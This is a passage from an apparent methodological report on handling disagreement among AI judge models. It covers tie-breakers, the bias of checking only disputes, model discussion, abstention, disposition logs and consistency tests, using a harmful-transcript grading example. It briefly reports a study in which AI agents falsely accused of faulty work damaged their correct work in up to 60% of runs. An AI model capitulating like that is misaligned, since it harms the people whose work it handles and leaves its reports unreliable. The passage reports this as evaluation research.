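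The annotator sided with GPT-5-mini in about 49% of the disputes and with Claude in 40% to 43%. In the remaining 8% to 10%, the annotator rejected both labels and supplied a third. A tie-breaker limited to the two models' labels would have been wrong in all of those cases. When the models used the discussions, they disagreed slightly more often about factual claims (41.4%) than about subjective ones (38.2%). Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that a factual claim can depend on a single detail that one model finds in a long paper and the other misses. Subjective claims are vaguer, and both models tend to give them a cautious label.

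An evaluator can also escalate an item when one judge is unsure, without waiting for two judges to disagree. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. A verdict from JEV costs about 277 times less than one from GPT-6 Astra. The system kept JEV's verdict if its highest probability reached a threshold and otherwise asked GPT-6 Astra. The team set the threshold before testing the system on 1,610 pairs of answers. The system sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra for every pair, and it cost 41% as much.

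The saving is smaller when the cheap judge is less accurate. On two new sets of tasks, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, the system escalated 74% of the pairs. It matched the stronger model's accuracy but saved only about a quarter of the cost. The method also can't catch errors that JEV makes with high confidence, since those items never reach the adjudicator. JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style.

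### The bias from checking only disputes

An evaluator who has an adjudicator check only disputed verdicts will overestimate a judge's accuracy. Medical researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when laboratories compared new DNA-based tests for chlamydia with the older method of growing the bacteria in a culture. Cultures miss some infections, so when the two methods disagreed, laboratories ran a further test on the sample and corrected the reference result if necessary. This became known as discrepant analysis. The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised it in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996), as did William Miller in *Bias in Discrepant Analysis* (1998).

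The procedure can raise the new test's score but never lower it. A disputed sample either remains an error or becomes a success, while an agreement can't become an error because nobody checks it again.

The same thing happens when an evaluator compares a judge with an imperfect answer key. Suppose the judge and the key agree on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, and both are wrong on 40 of those 900. A perfect adjudicator reviews the other 100 and sides with the judge on 45.

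| | Items | Judge is right | Judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and key agree | 900 | 860 | 40 |
| Judge and key disagree | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The evaluator counts all 900 agreements as correct, adds the 45 disputes that the judge won, and reports an accuracy of 94.5%. The true accuracy is (860 + 45) / 1,000, or 90.5%. The adjudicator made no mistakes, so the four-point gap comes entirely from the 40 shared errors. The judge's raw agreement with the key, 90.0%, would have been a more accurate estimate than the adjudicated figure.

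This also distorts comparisons between judges. A second judge that is also right on 905 items but shares only 10 errors with the key would have a reported accuracy of 91.5% after the same procedure. The first judge would appear three points better only because it makes more of the key's mistakes. This could easily happen if a model related to the first judge had written the key.

The remedy is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreements too, preferably mixed in with the disputes so that the adjudicator can't tell them apart. The estimate then becomes

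accuracy = [agreements × (1 − error rate in the sample) + disputes the judge won] / all items

If the adjudicator checks 100 of the 900 agreements and finds four errors, the estimated accuracy is (900 × 0.96 + 45) / 1,000 = 90.9%. The standard error is about 1.8 points, and checking 300 agreements would halve it. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues made a broader check of this kind, in which two people independently relabelled 300 of the 800 claims and resolved their few differences by discussion. The benchmark's labels matched theirs on 90.3% of those claims. Because they checked claims whether or not the models disagreed, they could also find errors that both models had made.

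Checking only disputed items is enough, however, to tell which of two judges is more accurate. When two judges agree on an item, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the worked case, the key was right in 55 disputes and the judge in 45, so the key is one point more accurate, however many errors they share. Li and colleagues had people review disputed benchmark labels without knowing which model had given which verdict. On 69 disputed items from one difficult benchmark, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with JEV on one. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more accurate than JEV on this benchmark, but it doesn't show how accurate either model is.

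The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against using results that discrepant analysis has altered. It also advises against comparing a new test with a combination of tests that includes the new test's result. Evaluators of AI make the second mistake when they measure a judge against the majority of a panel that includes it. In the example, A matches the panel's majority on 89 transcripts, B on 95 and C on 82. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because three judges that flipped coins would each match their own majority 75% of the time.

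### Letting the models discuss

Instead of bringing in an adjudicator at once, an evaluator can have the disagreeing models discuss the item. One well-known format is debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative alternative:

1. Each model gives its answer and an argument for it.
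2. In every later round, each model identifies the point on which the disagreement depends and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. The discussion ends when the models agree, or after five rounds.
4. A judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

The team used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of two strong models was initially right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the models they assessed.

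| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after separate arguments without discussion | 57.0% |
| Judge after cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| The better of the two strong models alone | 64.6% |

Choosing between the two models' answers at random would have given 50%, so debate did no better than chance here. Cooperative discussion beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. Its advantage averaged 4.3 points with one pair of strong models and 21.3 with the other. With one of the pairs, discussion was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judges but about three to four points behind for stronger ones. An evaluator who knew which model was generally better could have done slightly better by taking that model's answer.

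A worse drawback for an evaluator is that discussion can remove a disagreement without resolving it correctly. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. In most of the wrong results, therefore, the model that started with the right answer must have given it up. Jiang and colleagues call these agreement traps. If A, B and C discussed their 34 disputed transcripts, the panel could become unanimous on all 100 and still be wrong about some. Each judge should therefore record its verdict before the discussion, so that readers can see how many verdicts changed.

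### Leaving an item undecided

A panel can also abstain when its judges disagree. If all three judges had to agree, the panel would call 6 transcripts harmful and 60 harmless, and leave 34 undecided. A fair summary would say that the harmful rate is between 6% and 40%, assuming the unanimous verdicts are right. Reporting 6 out of 66 would leave out the undecided transcripts. The FDA likewise warns in its guidance against discarding equivocal test results.

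Abstaining usually makes the remaining verdicts more accurate, because the items left out tend to be the hard ones. Gan and colleagues had people label a deliberately difficult sample of about 80 explanations. The panel's majority matched the human labels 75.9% of the time, and this rose to 91.3% when only unanimous verdicts counted. The higher figure applies only to the easier part of the sample, so a report needs to state how many items the panel decided as well as how accurate it was.

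Gan's team also tested a rule against self-judging. When a model on the panel had written the explanation, it lost its vote, and the panel abstained unless the other two judges agreed. This kept 90.7% of the responses. Such a rule only removes items on which a model's vote about its own output was decisive. It can't reverse a verdict, because two judges who agree were already a majority.

An individual judge can also decline to take a side if its instructions offer a suitable verdict, but judges often don't use it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested a panel of three models on a fact-checking dataset that labels claims as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. The panel received 150 claims labeled as conflicting, together with the evidence on both sides. The instructions explained when to answer "conflicting", told the judges not to reduce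 such cases to one side, and gave three examples. The panel's majority still answered "supported" or "refuted" for 28 of the claims (18.7%). One was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified it for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Four newer models, tested individually, took a side on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims. When the instructions only listed the four verdicts, they did so on 59% to 64%. The judges also took sides on claims labeled in the dataset as not having enough evidence, so the problem isn't specific to conflicts.

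Other rules reduced these errors, but they made the panel worse at judging clear claims.

| Rule | Conflicting claims given a one-sided verdict | Clear claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Majority, but abstain if average confidence is below 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |

The confidence threshold works poorly because the panel was nearly as confident when it wrongly took a side (0.90 on average) as when it correctly took one (0.93). Asking models directly whether the evidence points both ways may work better. When Xu put this to the newer models as a separate question, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had taken a side. The test did not pass Xu's preset validity checks for the other two models. The error rates also depend on the dataset's labels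 being right, and Xu planned an independent human check of the labels but did not complete it.

### Errors that the judges share

All three votes were available for 27 of the panel's 28 incorrect one-sided verdicts. In 13 of these, two judges outvoted a third that had voted "conflicting". Treating any "conflicting" vote as decisive reduced the errors from 28 to 15, the drop expected from correcting those 13. In the other 14, all three judges chose the same side, so no way of counting their votes could have produced the right answer.

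Voting cancels out errors that differ between judges. If each judge is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items and the errors are independent, a panel quickly becomes very accurate as judges are added. But if half of each judge's errors fall on the same items for every judge, and only the rest are independent, the panel will be wrong on at least 10% of items, however many judges it has.

| Number of judges | Majority's error rate, all errors independent | Majority's error rate, half of each judge's errors shared |
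|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

When judges share errors, adding more judges can't bring the majority's error rate below 10%. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few judges.

A vote can strengthen a tendency that the judges share. When Xu removed "conflicting" from the list of verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone took a side on 84.0% of the conflicting claims, while the panel's majority vote took a side on 88.7%. The effect did not appear on a second dataset, so it does not always hold. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which three inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Sending those items to any of the three would have added cost and made the errors look confirmed, while correcting very few of them.

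Choosing judges from different companies may reduce the overlap in their errors, but it doesn't guarantee independence, as Han and Kim found when their two best judges made the same mistake. If a rule sends only disputes to an adjudicator, the adjudicator never sees the mistakes that all the judges share. To catch those, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as items with known answers or a human check of unanimous verdicts.

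A small check that finds nothing harmful still leaves some doubt. Suppose a person reads a random 20 of the 60 transcripts that no judge flagged and finds nothing harmful. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as six of the 60 could still be harmful. If the majority's 17 flags were all correct and it missed no other harmful transcripts, the true rate could then be as high as 23%.

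## Deciding and recording what becomes of each disagreement

A voting rule gives every disputed transcript a verdict, but it doesn't explain why the judges disagreed. If judge C flagged a transcript because it misread a quotation, the other two should outvote it. If the rubric never specified whether partial instructions count as harmful, the vote hides a question that the team should have answered. A full disposition protocol separates such cases in seven steps:

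1. Keep every judge's raw verdict and never overwrite it.
2. Find the disagreements with a trigger fixed in advance, and add a random sample of the items on which the judges agreed.
3. Hide the models' identities from whoever decides.
4. Sort each disagreement by its cause.
5. Apply the rule that the plan sets for that cause.
6. Record the outcome, the reason and who decided.
7. Account for every item in the final report, including the unresolved ones.

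Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) used versions of steps 1, 2, 3 and 7 in *CAUSALVERIFY*. Step 6 draws on the review records that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*. The list of causes in step 4 and the matching rules in step 5 combine partial schemes from several studies. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

### When eight of nine models contradict the answer key

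CausalVerify tests whether language models can plan and carry out a causal analysis, such as estimating the effect of a policy. Nine models read short descriptions of 23 published studies and committed to a research design for each before seeing any data. AI agents from the Claude family acted as adjudicators, working under the team's rulings. They compared six parts of each of the 194 valid designs with an answer key, which gave 1,164 verdicts. They saw the designs for one study at a time, in shuffled order and without the models' names or later results.

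If at least eight of the nine designs for a study had the same mismatch with the key, the team had the key reviewed. The models might have shared a mistake, but the key might also have been wrong or have required something that the description left out. This rule led to 30 reviews. The reviewers, also AI agents, received the key's claim, the description and the original paper, but not the designs or the number of mismatches. They ruled separately on whether the paper supported the key and whether a model could have worked out the answer from the description. If the key was right but the description left the answer open, the team did not count that part of the design. If the key was wrong, the team left the study out of this part of the benchmark instead of correcting the key.

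Agreement among the models therefore only started a review, and the decision depended on whether the models had the information they needed. The team went on to ask the same question about every similar mismatch, even if only one model had made it. Otherwise, the scoring would have forgiven a model for a gap in the description only when nearly all the others had stumbled over it too. The team froze three rules for this stage before it learned which model had produced which design:

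- The part about calculating standard errors no longer counted for any study, because none of the 23 descriptions specified a method.
- Every mismatch that had not triggered a review received the same ruling as its reviewed counterpart, item by item.
- Each remaining mismatch counted against the model only on a listed ground, such as misreading a quantity that the description stated.

| Final outcome | Verdicts |
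|---|---|
| Match with the key | 760 |
| Mismatch that counts against the model | 75 |
| Mismatch declared void | 318 |
| Unresolved | 8 |
| Not applicable | 3 |
| Total | 1,164 |

These decisions raised the number of designs with no critical mismatch. It was 23 of 187 under the raw verdicts, 55 once the part about standard errors stopped counting, and 140 after the remaining voids. Zhang and colleagues froze their rules after reading the verdicts but before seeing the models' identities. They therefore could not favour one model, but they could still have favoured a higher pass rate for all of them. They disclose this and base no claim on the level of the pass rate.

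Reviewing only mismatches also means that the score can only rise, as in discrepant analysis. As a partial check, the team had a random sample of 123 of the 614 scored matches adjudicated again and found three errors. At that rate, the unchecked matches would contain about 12 more. If each of these fell in a different passing design, the number of passes would drop from 140 to 128, a small change compared with the effect of the voids.

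The study also keeps a dated list of six amendments to its frozen test materials and marks two as made after seeing results. One followed a pilot run in which a model's estimates were about 1,000 times too large because the task had left the unit of measurement unclear. The team clarified the unit for later runs and counted the pilot run as neither a failure nor a pass.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

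Zhang's rules mainly separate a model's mistakes from faults in the test. Judges also disagree for other reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judge noise | The judge changes its verdict on a rerun | Use the verdict it gives in most of three runs |
| Faulty answer key or test item | The source contradicts the key, or the item lacks necessary information | Exclude the item for every system tested |
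| Different standards | One judge departs from the others in the same direction on many items | Apply the written definition to all of them |
| Ambiguous item | Careful readers can defend either verdict under the written definition | Leave it unresolved and include it in a range |
| Real error | A passage in the material contradicts the verdict | Correct the verdict and quote the passage |

The plan should also fix the order of these checks, since one disagreement can have several causes. Reruns are a sensible first check because they are inexpensive and require no judgement. The adjudicator should consider real error only after ruling out the other explanations, because someone who dislikes a verdict can easily call it an error.

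In the running example, C is the only judge to flag 16 transcripts, while A alone flags three and B alone flags four. C may therefore be using a broader definition of harm. If the rubric requires usable instructions and C flags any mention of a dangerous topic, the team can reject those flags for the same reason. If the rubric doesn't define harm that closely, the transcripts are ambiguous, and outvoting C would hide the gap in the rubric.

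Two medical studies offer partial precedents for this sorting. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled every disagreement between two annotators and sorted most of the disagreements into five categories. The categories distinguished errors that would change a clinical decision from those that would not, and included one for ambiguous questions or evidence. When only one annotator had answered, the haematologist checked that answer independently.

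*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, asked reviewers to look again at cases where they had contradicted a reference panel. They could revise their verdict, keep it or call the case ambiguous, and they gave a one-line reason for their choice. This time they saw the panel's reasoning and additional arguments for its verdict, which probably pressured them to agree with it. To counter this, the instructions stated that keeping their verdict was acceptable and would not count as an error.

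A similar problem arises when a team asks a judge model to reconsider. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely told AI agents that work the agents had done correctly was causing problems. The agents had no way to check the accusation, and the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Depending on the model, they damaged the work in up to 60% of runs, and stronger models often did so after finding evidence that it was correct. These agents were not grading anything, so the rate may not apply to judges. Still, a judge's admission that it was wrong is weak evidence that it was, and the log should cite the passage that contradicts the verdict.

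### Sending disagreements to people

For some tasks, several verdicts can be reasonable, so a vote would discard information. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about the foods that shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. Four models labelled each comment's position and main argument. The team kept every label, recorded which model gave it, and sorted the comments by type of disagreement.

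| Type of disagreement | Models choose their own labels | Models use an expert's list of 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 377 |
| Two different arguments | 175 | 617 |
| Three or four different arguments | 987 | 156 |
| Support or opposition | 80 | 110 |

The expert's list made the models agree more often, but Najera and colleagues argue that it suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. Some of the increase is automatic, because models choosing from fewer labels will pick the same one more often. The models' choice of argument matched human labels only 41% to 70% of the time, so agreement on a category did not guarantee that the category was right.

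In the proposed pipeline, people review the comments on which models still differ and decide whether to combine the labels. They may have a lot to read, since the models disagreed on 883 comments (70% of the total) even with the expert's list. Limiting human review to the last two types would reduce the number to 266 but miss most of the cases in which two arguments compete.

The team also had a person label 40 comments before and after seeing the models' labels. The annotator changed 21 labels, 12 to a framing that a model had already used and nine to a new one. No comparison group reread the comments without seeing the models' labels, so some of these changes might have come from rereading alone. But the models may also have influenced the annotator, who could see which model had proposed each idea. An adjudicator should therefore record an independent verdict first, and then see the judges'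 reasons without their names.

### Outcomes and reasons

An evaluator also needs a fixed set of outcomes for disagreements. Chen and colleagues built Brain Researcher, a system in which AI agents analyse brain scans and a review layer assigns each scientific claim to one of six states. The last column of the table adapts these states to disputes between judges, which they were not designed for.

| State | Condition for a scientific claim | Equivalent for a disputed verdict |
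|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Holds in most defensible versions of the analysis, and no single choice reverses it | Upheld |
| Qualified | Holds only under named conditions | Upheld under one stated reading of the rubric |
| Revised | Fails a check, then passes after a redesign | Judged again after a repair to the item |
| Blocked | A problem with the data or design prevents a firm conclusion | Excluded |
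| Rejected | Fails the relevant test | Rejected |
| Deferred | Passes internal checks but awaits outside evidence | Unresolved |

Chen and colleagues treat escalation to a human as a step toward one of these states. Evaluators should do the same, so an item still with the adjudicator on publication day counts as unresolved.

The "qualified" state is useful when disagreement follows a pattern. In a study of schizophrenia, 12 of 24 comparisons supported one hypothesis about brain connectivity. All the comparisons that used either of two connectivity measures supported it, and none that used the other two measures did. Reporting only that half of the comparisons supported the hypothesis would have hidden that the result depended entirely on the measure.

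The same study also shows why the raw results matter. A coding agent counted every statistically significant comparison as support, even when the effect was in the wrong direction. The automated review missed this error, but a person noticed it while inspecting the code and outputs. The team could then rescore the comparisons, and added a check on the direction of effects.

The recorded reason has to be specific enough for an outsider to use. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that a reader should be able to use a decision's record to explain the decision, see what it can and can't support, derive it again and challenge it. A reason such as "Adjudicator disagreed with judge A" meets none of these requirements. When a decision rests on judgement and can't be derived mechanically, Brandes asks for this to be stated in the record.

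### A log for four transcripts

Suppose that the red-teaming team had registered this protocol instead of a majority vote. Four rows of its log might look like this:

| Transcript | A | B | C | Cause | Outcome | Reason | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Harmful | Not | Not | Judge noise | Rejected | A answered "not harmful" in both reruns | Rerun rule |
| 31 | Not | Harmful | Harmful | Real error | Upheld | The last paragraph gives working steps; A's explanation covers only the opening refusal | Adjudicator 1 |
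| 58 | Not | Not | Harmful | Ambiguous item | Unresolved | The reply names a method without steps, which the rubric doesn't cover | Adjudicators 1 and 2 |
| 77 | Not | Harmful | Harmful | Faulty test item | Excluded | The file lacks the user's second message, so the request is unknown | Adjudicator 1 |

The full log would also include the date of each decision and a link to the judges' complete outputs. Suppose the team upheld the flags on 8 of the other 30 disputed transcripts, rejected them on 19 and left 3 unresolved. With the 66 undisputed transcripts included, the totals would be 15 harmful, 80 not harmful, 4 unresolved and 1 excluded. The team would report a rate of 15% to 19% of the 99 valid transcripts.

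A reader who prefers another rule can ignore the team's decisions and use the columns for judges A, B and C. All three judges flagged six transcripts, which count as harmful under every rule. A majority vote adds 11 of the disputed transcripts, for a total of 17, and using judge C alone adds 25, for a total of 31.

| Rule | 12 | 31 | 58 | 77 | Harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's decisions | No | Yes | Unresolved | Excluded | 15 to 19 of 99 |
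| Majority of three | No | Yes | No | Yes | 17 of 100 |
| Judge C alone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31 of 100 |
| One flag is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 of 100 |

The reader can also overrule a single decision. Someone who suspects that the team excluded transcript 77 for convenience can count it as harmful, which makes the harmful share 16% to 20% of all 100 transcripts. All of these calculations require the raw verdicts and the list of outcomes.

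### The adjudication statement

Few readers will work through a log, so an evaluation also needs a short summary of how it reached its verdicts. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, proposes an "adjudication statement" with eight items, based on the practice of wargaming, where umpires also rule on questions without a correct answer. The red-teaming team could fill it in as follows:

| Item | Entry |
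|---|---|
| Method | Three judges apply a written rubric and can't abstain; the registered protocol settles disputes |
| Judges | Exact versions, providers, settings, calling software and treatment of refusals |
| Rubric | Full text, and the order in which the judges saw the transcripts |
| Agreement between judges | Kappa of 0.32 for the panel |
| Judges' share of the score | All of it, since no mechanical check contributes |
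| Human audit | Who read the sample of undisputed transcripts, its size, and the share of verdicts they disagreed with |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | The number of graded items on which each headline claim rests |
| Repeat run | Share of verdicts that each judge changes when it grades all 100 transcripts again |

The repeat run has to cover all the transcripts, because rerunning only the 34 disputed ones would make the judges look less consistent than they are.

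Epstein included the number of rulings because conclusions from the same evaluation can differ greatly in their support. In the AI-refereed exercise the paper examines, one finding rested on 190 of 378 rulings and another on 15. For a rate, stating how many decisions would have to change before the conclusion fails is also useful. If 15 of 99 transcripts were judged harmful, a claim that the rate exceeds 10% would still hold after five of those judgments were reversed, but a claim that it exceeds 15% would fail after one.

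Epstein also fills in the statement for the paper itself. The entry for the human audit is "None", and the exact versions of the judges are missing because nobody recorded them. Researchers can therefore complete the statement honestly for an evaluation with serious weaknesses, and readers will know where those weaknesses are.

### What the protocol costs

The original run needed 300 verdicts. A full repeat adds 300, and a third run on the 34 disputed transcripts adds 102, for a total of 702. The calls cost little compared with human time. Reading and logging all 34 disputed transcripts and 13 undisputed ones would take one person almost 12 hours, at 15 minutes each. A benchmark with thousands of items would need a team of readers.

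Evaluators often save time by having a stronger model review disagreements before people do. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), four models checked automated software workflows against a list of good practices and disagreed on 988 items. GPT-5 sided with the majority on 564, which the study treated as resolved, and people then checked 79 of the remaining 424. The paper notes that GPT-5 amplified the weaker models' consensus and did not supply a ground truth. Having people check a random sample of the 564 would have shown how often that consensus was wrong.

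*Graduated Dissent* (2026) proposes using a fixed amount of checking where it is likely to reveal the most. A model compares the answers and either accepts them, accepts the majority answer and notes the disagreement, or escalates to a resource-intensive check such as a formal proof. The paper reports no test results for the proposal, and it acknowledges that the comparing model may share the blind spots of the models it compares and so dismiss an important disagreement as noise.

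The team can also do only as much review as its conclusion requires. If it only needs to know whether the attack success rate exceeds 5%, the six unanimous flags are enough, provided a person confirms them. The team would have to register this shortcut in advance.

### Reasons written to fit the result

A detailed log can make a selective result look more rigorous than it is. An adjudicator who wants a low rate can label the transcripts that would raise it as ambiguous or faulty and write a plausible reason for each. A language model can produce such reasons for either verdict in seconds.

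Automatic checks offer little protection against empty or false decision records. Brandes took three invented records, made 164 variants with one defect each, and ran them through a program that checks their format. The program rejected every variant that lacked a required field but none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits were all blank, and it would accept one with false contents. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the content or timing of records, or falsifying them.

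Recording reasons at the time of the decision helps to some extent. American courts generally judge a government agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, not by new ones offered later. Brandes applies the same idea to decision records, because a reader can't distinguish an honest reason written afterwards from a rationalisation. Chen's system labels a record as made after the fact if no sealed plan preceded the analysis. But a reason recorded at the time can still be a pretext if the adjudicator knew which outcome would help.

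The better protection is to limit what the adjudicator knows and can gain. The adjudicator should not see the running total or the models' names. The report should give a range that counts unresolved items both ways, so that calling a harmful transcript ambiguous doesn't remove it from the upper figure. A second calculation should do the same for excluded items. A second person can then decide a random sample of the disputes from the raw material, without seeing the recorded reasons. Readers can also list the decisions that depart from a simple majority vote and check whether most of them move the result the way the evaluator would prefer. If most do, that doesn't prove bias, since one judge may have been too strict, but readers will know which reasons to check first.

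## What tests of these procedures have found

A good procedure for handling disagreement gives similar results when repeated, gives correct results, and makes it hard for evaluators to pick the result they want. A procedure can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, an honest evaluator can accurately report the verdicts of a bad panel. Four studies from August to October 2026 changed part of a procedure and measured the effect. They give fairly good evidence about consistency and weaker evidence about accuracy. None observed an evaluator with a reason to cherry-pick, although some newer work on data analysis comes closer.

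### The instruction mattered more than the panel

The largest test is the audit of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute 5,898 candidate errors. They agreed to reject 4,663 and keep 423, and disagreed on the other 812. GPT-5.4, the tie-breaker, upheld 195 of those, which brought the audit's total to 618 findings.

The two models agreed on 86.2% of the candidates, but their kappa was only 0.44. Claude kept 9.4% and GPT-5.5 kept 18.7%. Claude had proposed all the candidates, so it was evidently not lenient towards its own suggestions.

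The team stored each model's verdict before the tie-break, so it could compare the panel with its individual members. It also had Claude review 1,295 candidates from a sample of 115 notes again under a more lenient instruction. The strict instruction was to refute a candidate if the model could defensibly do so, and to reject it when uncertain. The lenient one was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even for a minor or arguable problem.

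| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude alone, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tie-breaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude alone, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of verified candidates by almost 70 percentage points. Adding a second model family and a tie-breaker to Claude raised it by one point, which could easily be chance. This panel kept 38 candidates that Claude alone had rejected and dropped 25 that Claude had kept. The number of notes with an error stayed the same, because the panel added five notes to the list and removed five others.

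The instruction had a larger effect than any choice of tie-breaker could have had. The panel would have verified 7% of the full set if the tie-breaker had rejected all 812 disputed candidates, and 21% if it had upheld them all. An evaluator could truthfully say that models from two companies verified the findings without mentioning the instruction, which did the most to determine how many findings there were.

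The instruction also affected which errors and products looked worst. The panel verified only 4.3% of the sampled complaints about text in the wrong section of a note, while the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%. The share of verified candidates was about 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, which also reversed the order of the two worst scribes. The maker of either of those two scribes could therefore choose an instruction that made the other look worse.

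Vaugrante and Hagendorff, by contrast, found that the choice of model affected a judge's leniency more than the prompt did. The two results may be compatible, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges only had to classify answers as accurate or not, which probably leaves less room for different standards. Fox's two instructions set different standards for what counts as an error. The choice of model still mattered in the audit, since using GPT-5.5 alone would have roughly doubled the share of notes recorded as having an error.

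A panel's membership may matter more when its judges are weaker. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgements from four older families of open models. Each family favoured answers from its own models, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's membership altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the families. However, swapping the order of two answers reversed these judges' verdicts in 55.4% of pairs, so the 18.5% figure may not apply to better judges.

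### A second run of the same judge

Fox's team ran its panel only once, so the audit can't show how many of the 618 findings would appear again in a second run. Epstein, who proposed the adjudication statement, measured this kind of consistency in nine games of a scripted wargame with 378 player actions. For each action, the player states the odds of success and lists arguments for and against. An adjudicator turns these into a target and a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the target. Epstein kept every action and die roll the same and changed only the adjudicator, so any difference in outcome had to come from the rulings.

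The game's rulebook calculates the target from the player's stated odds:

target = (100 − stated odds in per cent) / 5 + 1

An action with stated odds of 60% has a target of 9. In Epstein's example, the die shows 10 and the modifier is +2, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling without the rulebook, set a target of 12 and no modifier, so the same roll of 10 failed.

Epstein then had two judges rule on all the actions again. In one version, the judge started from the rulebook's numbers and could adjust them, and in the other, it set the target itself. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed on the second run.

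| Judge | Adjusts the rulebook's numbers | Rules freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary, and the rulebook alone would always give the same outcome. The consistency also has a drawback, because the rulebook relies on the player's own claim. A player who claimed odds of 80% instead of 60% would face a target of 5 instead of 9. Judges that started from the rulebook followed these claims much more closely than judges that ruled freely. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be a very stable judge that relies on the tested model's own account of its success.

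Variation between reruns could account for most of the disagreement between the two judges. When they ruled freely, Claude and Gemini gave different outcomes for 17.5% of the actions, compared with the 14.7% expected from their reruns alone. With the rulebook, the figures were 7.7% and 4.4%. Replacing one judge with the other therefore added about three percentage points of disagreement under either method, using the same subtraction that Yorke used for Arena-Hard. Nine games are too few to be sure that this excess is above zero.

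Epstein also tested a panel of four judges from different companies. The judges ruled freely and separately, and the median of their estimates decided each action. Compared with the rulebook, the panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so most of the changes were not visible in the total, as in Yorke's test.

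Wide disagreement within the panel did not show which rulings depended on the choice of adjudicator, although Epstein had predicted before the experiment that it would. The panel departed from the rulebook on 9.1% of the actions where its members were closest together and on 10.5% of those where they were furthest apart. The rulebook is not a standard of correctness, so disagreement might still help to find errors. The judges could also answer "not sure", which the study defined as a confidence below 0.4. The lowest confidence across 1,511 rulings was 0.56, so a protocol that escalated only the verdicts a judge was unsure about would have escalated none.

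The changes affected one of the exercise's published conclusions. A new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. Rerunning the single judges also sometimes raised this count and sometimes lowered it. An evaluator could therefore have reported that it happened in two thirds of the games or in all of them, based on the same actions and die rolls.

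The experiment can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no people ruled on the same actions. It also covers only one scenario. Epstein founded the consultancy that runs the exercise and acknowledges that the firm could profit from wider use of these methods.

### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

When judges disagree, the cause may be an unclear rubric, and a team may want to rewrite the clauses in dispute. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a procedure for doing this without any human labels:

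1. A model splits the rubric into separate clauses.
2. Five judges from three companies apply each clause to a set of practice items.
3. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrites the clauses on which the judges disagree most, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons.
4. The judges score new items with the edited rubric.

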